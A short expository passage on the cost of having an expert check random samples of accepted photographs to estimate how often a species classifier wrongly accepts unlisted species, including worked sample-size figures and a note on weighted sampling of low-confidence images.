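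An expert would have to check a random sample of the accepted photographs to find those mistakes, which takes a lot of work when novel species are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 accepted photographs show unlisted species. A random sample of 400 would contain two on average, far too few for a reliable estimate of novel recall. Finding about 20 would mean checking 4,000 photographs. Sampling low-confidence photographs more heavily, and weighting the results to correct for this, would take less work but could still miss species that the classifier confidently mistakes for listed ones. The expert would also need to repeat the check after each group of new species joins the list.
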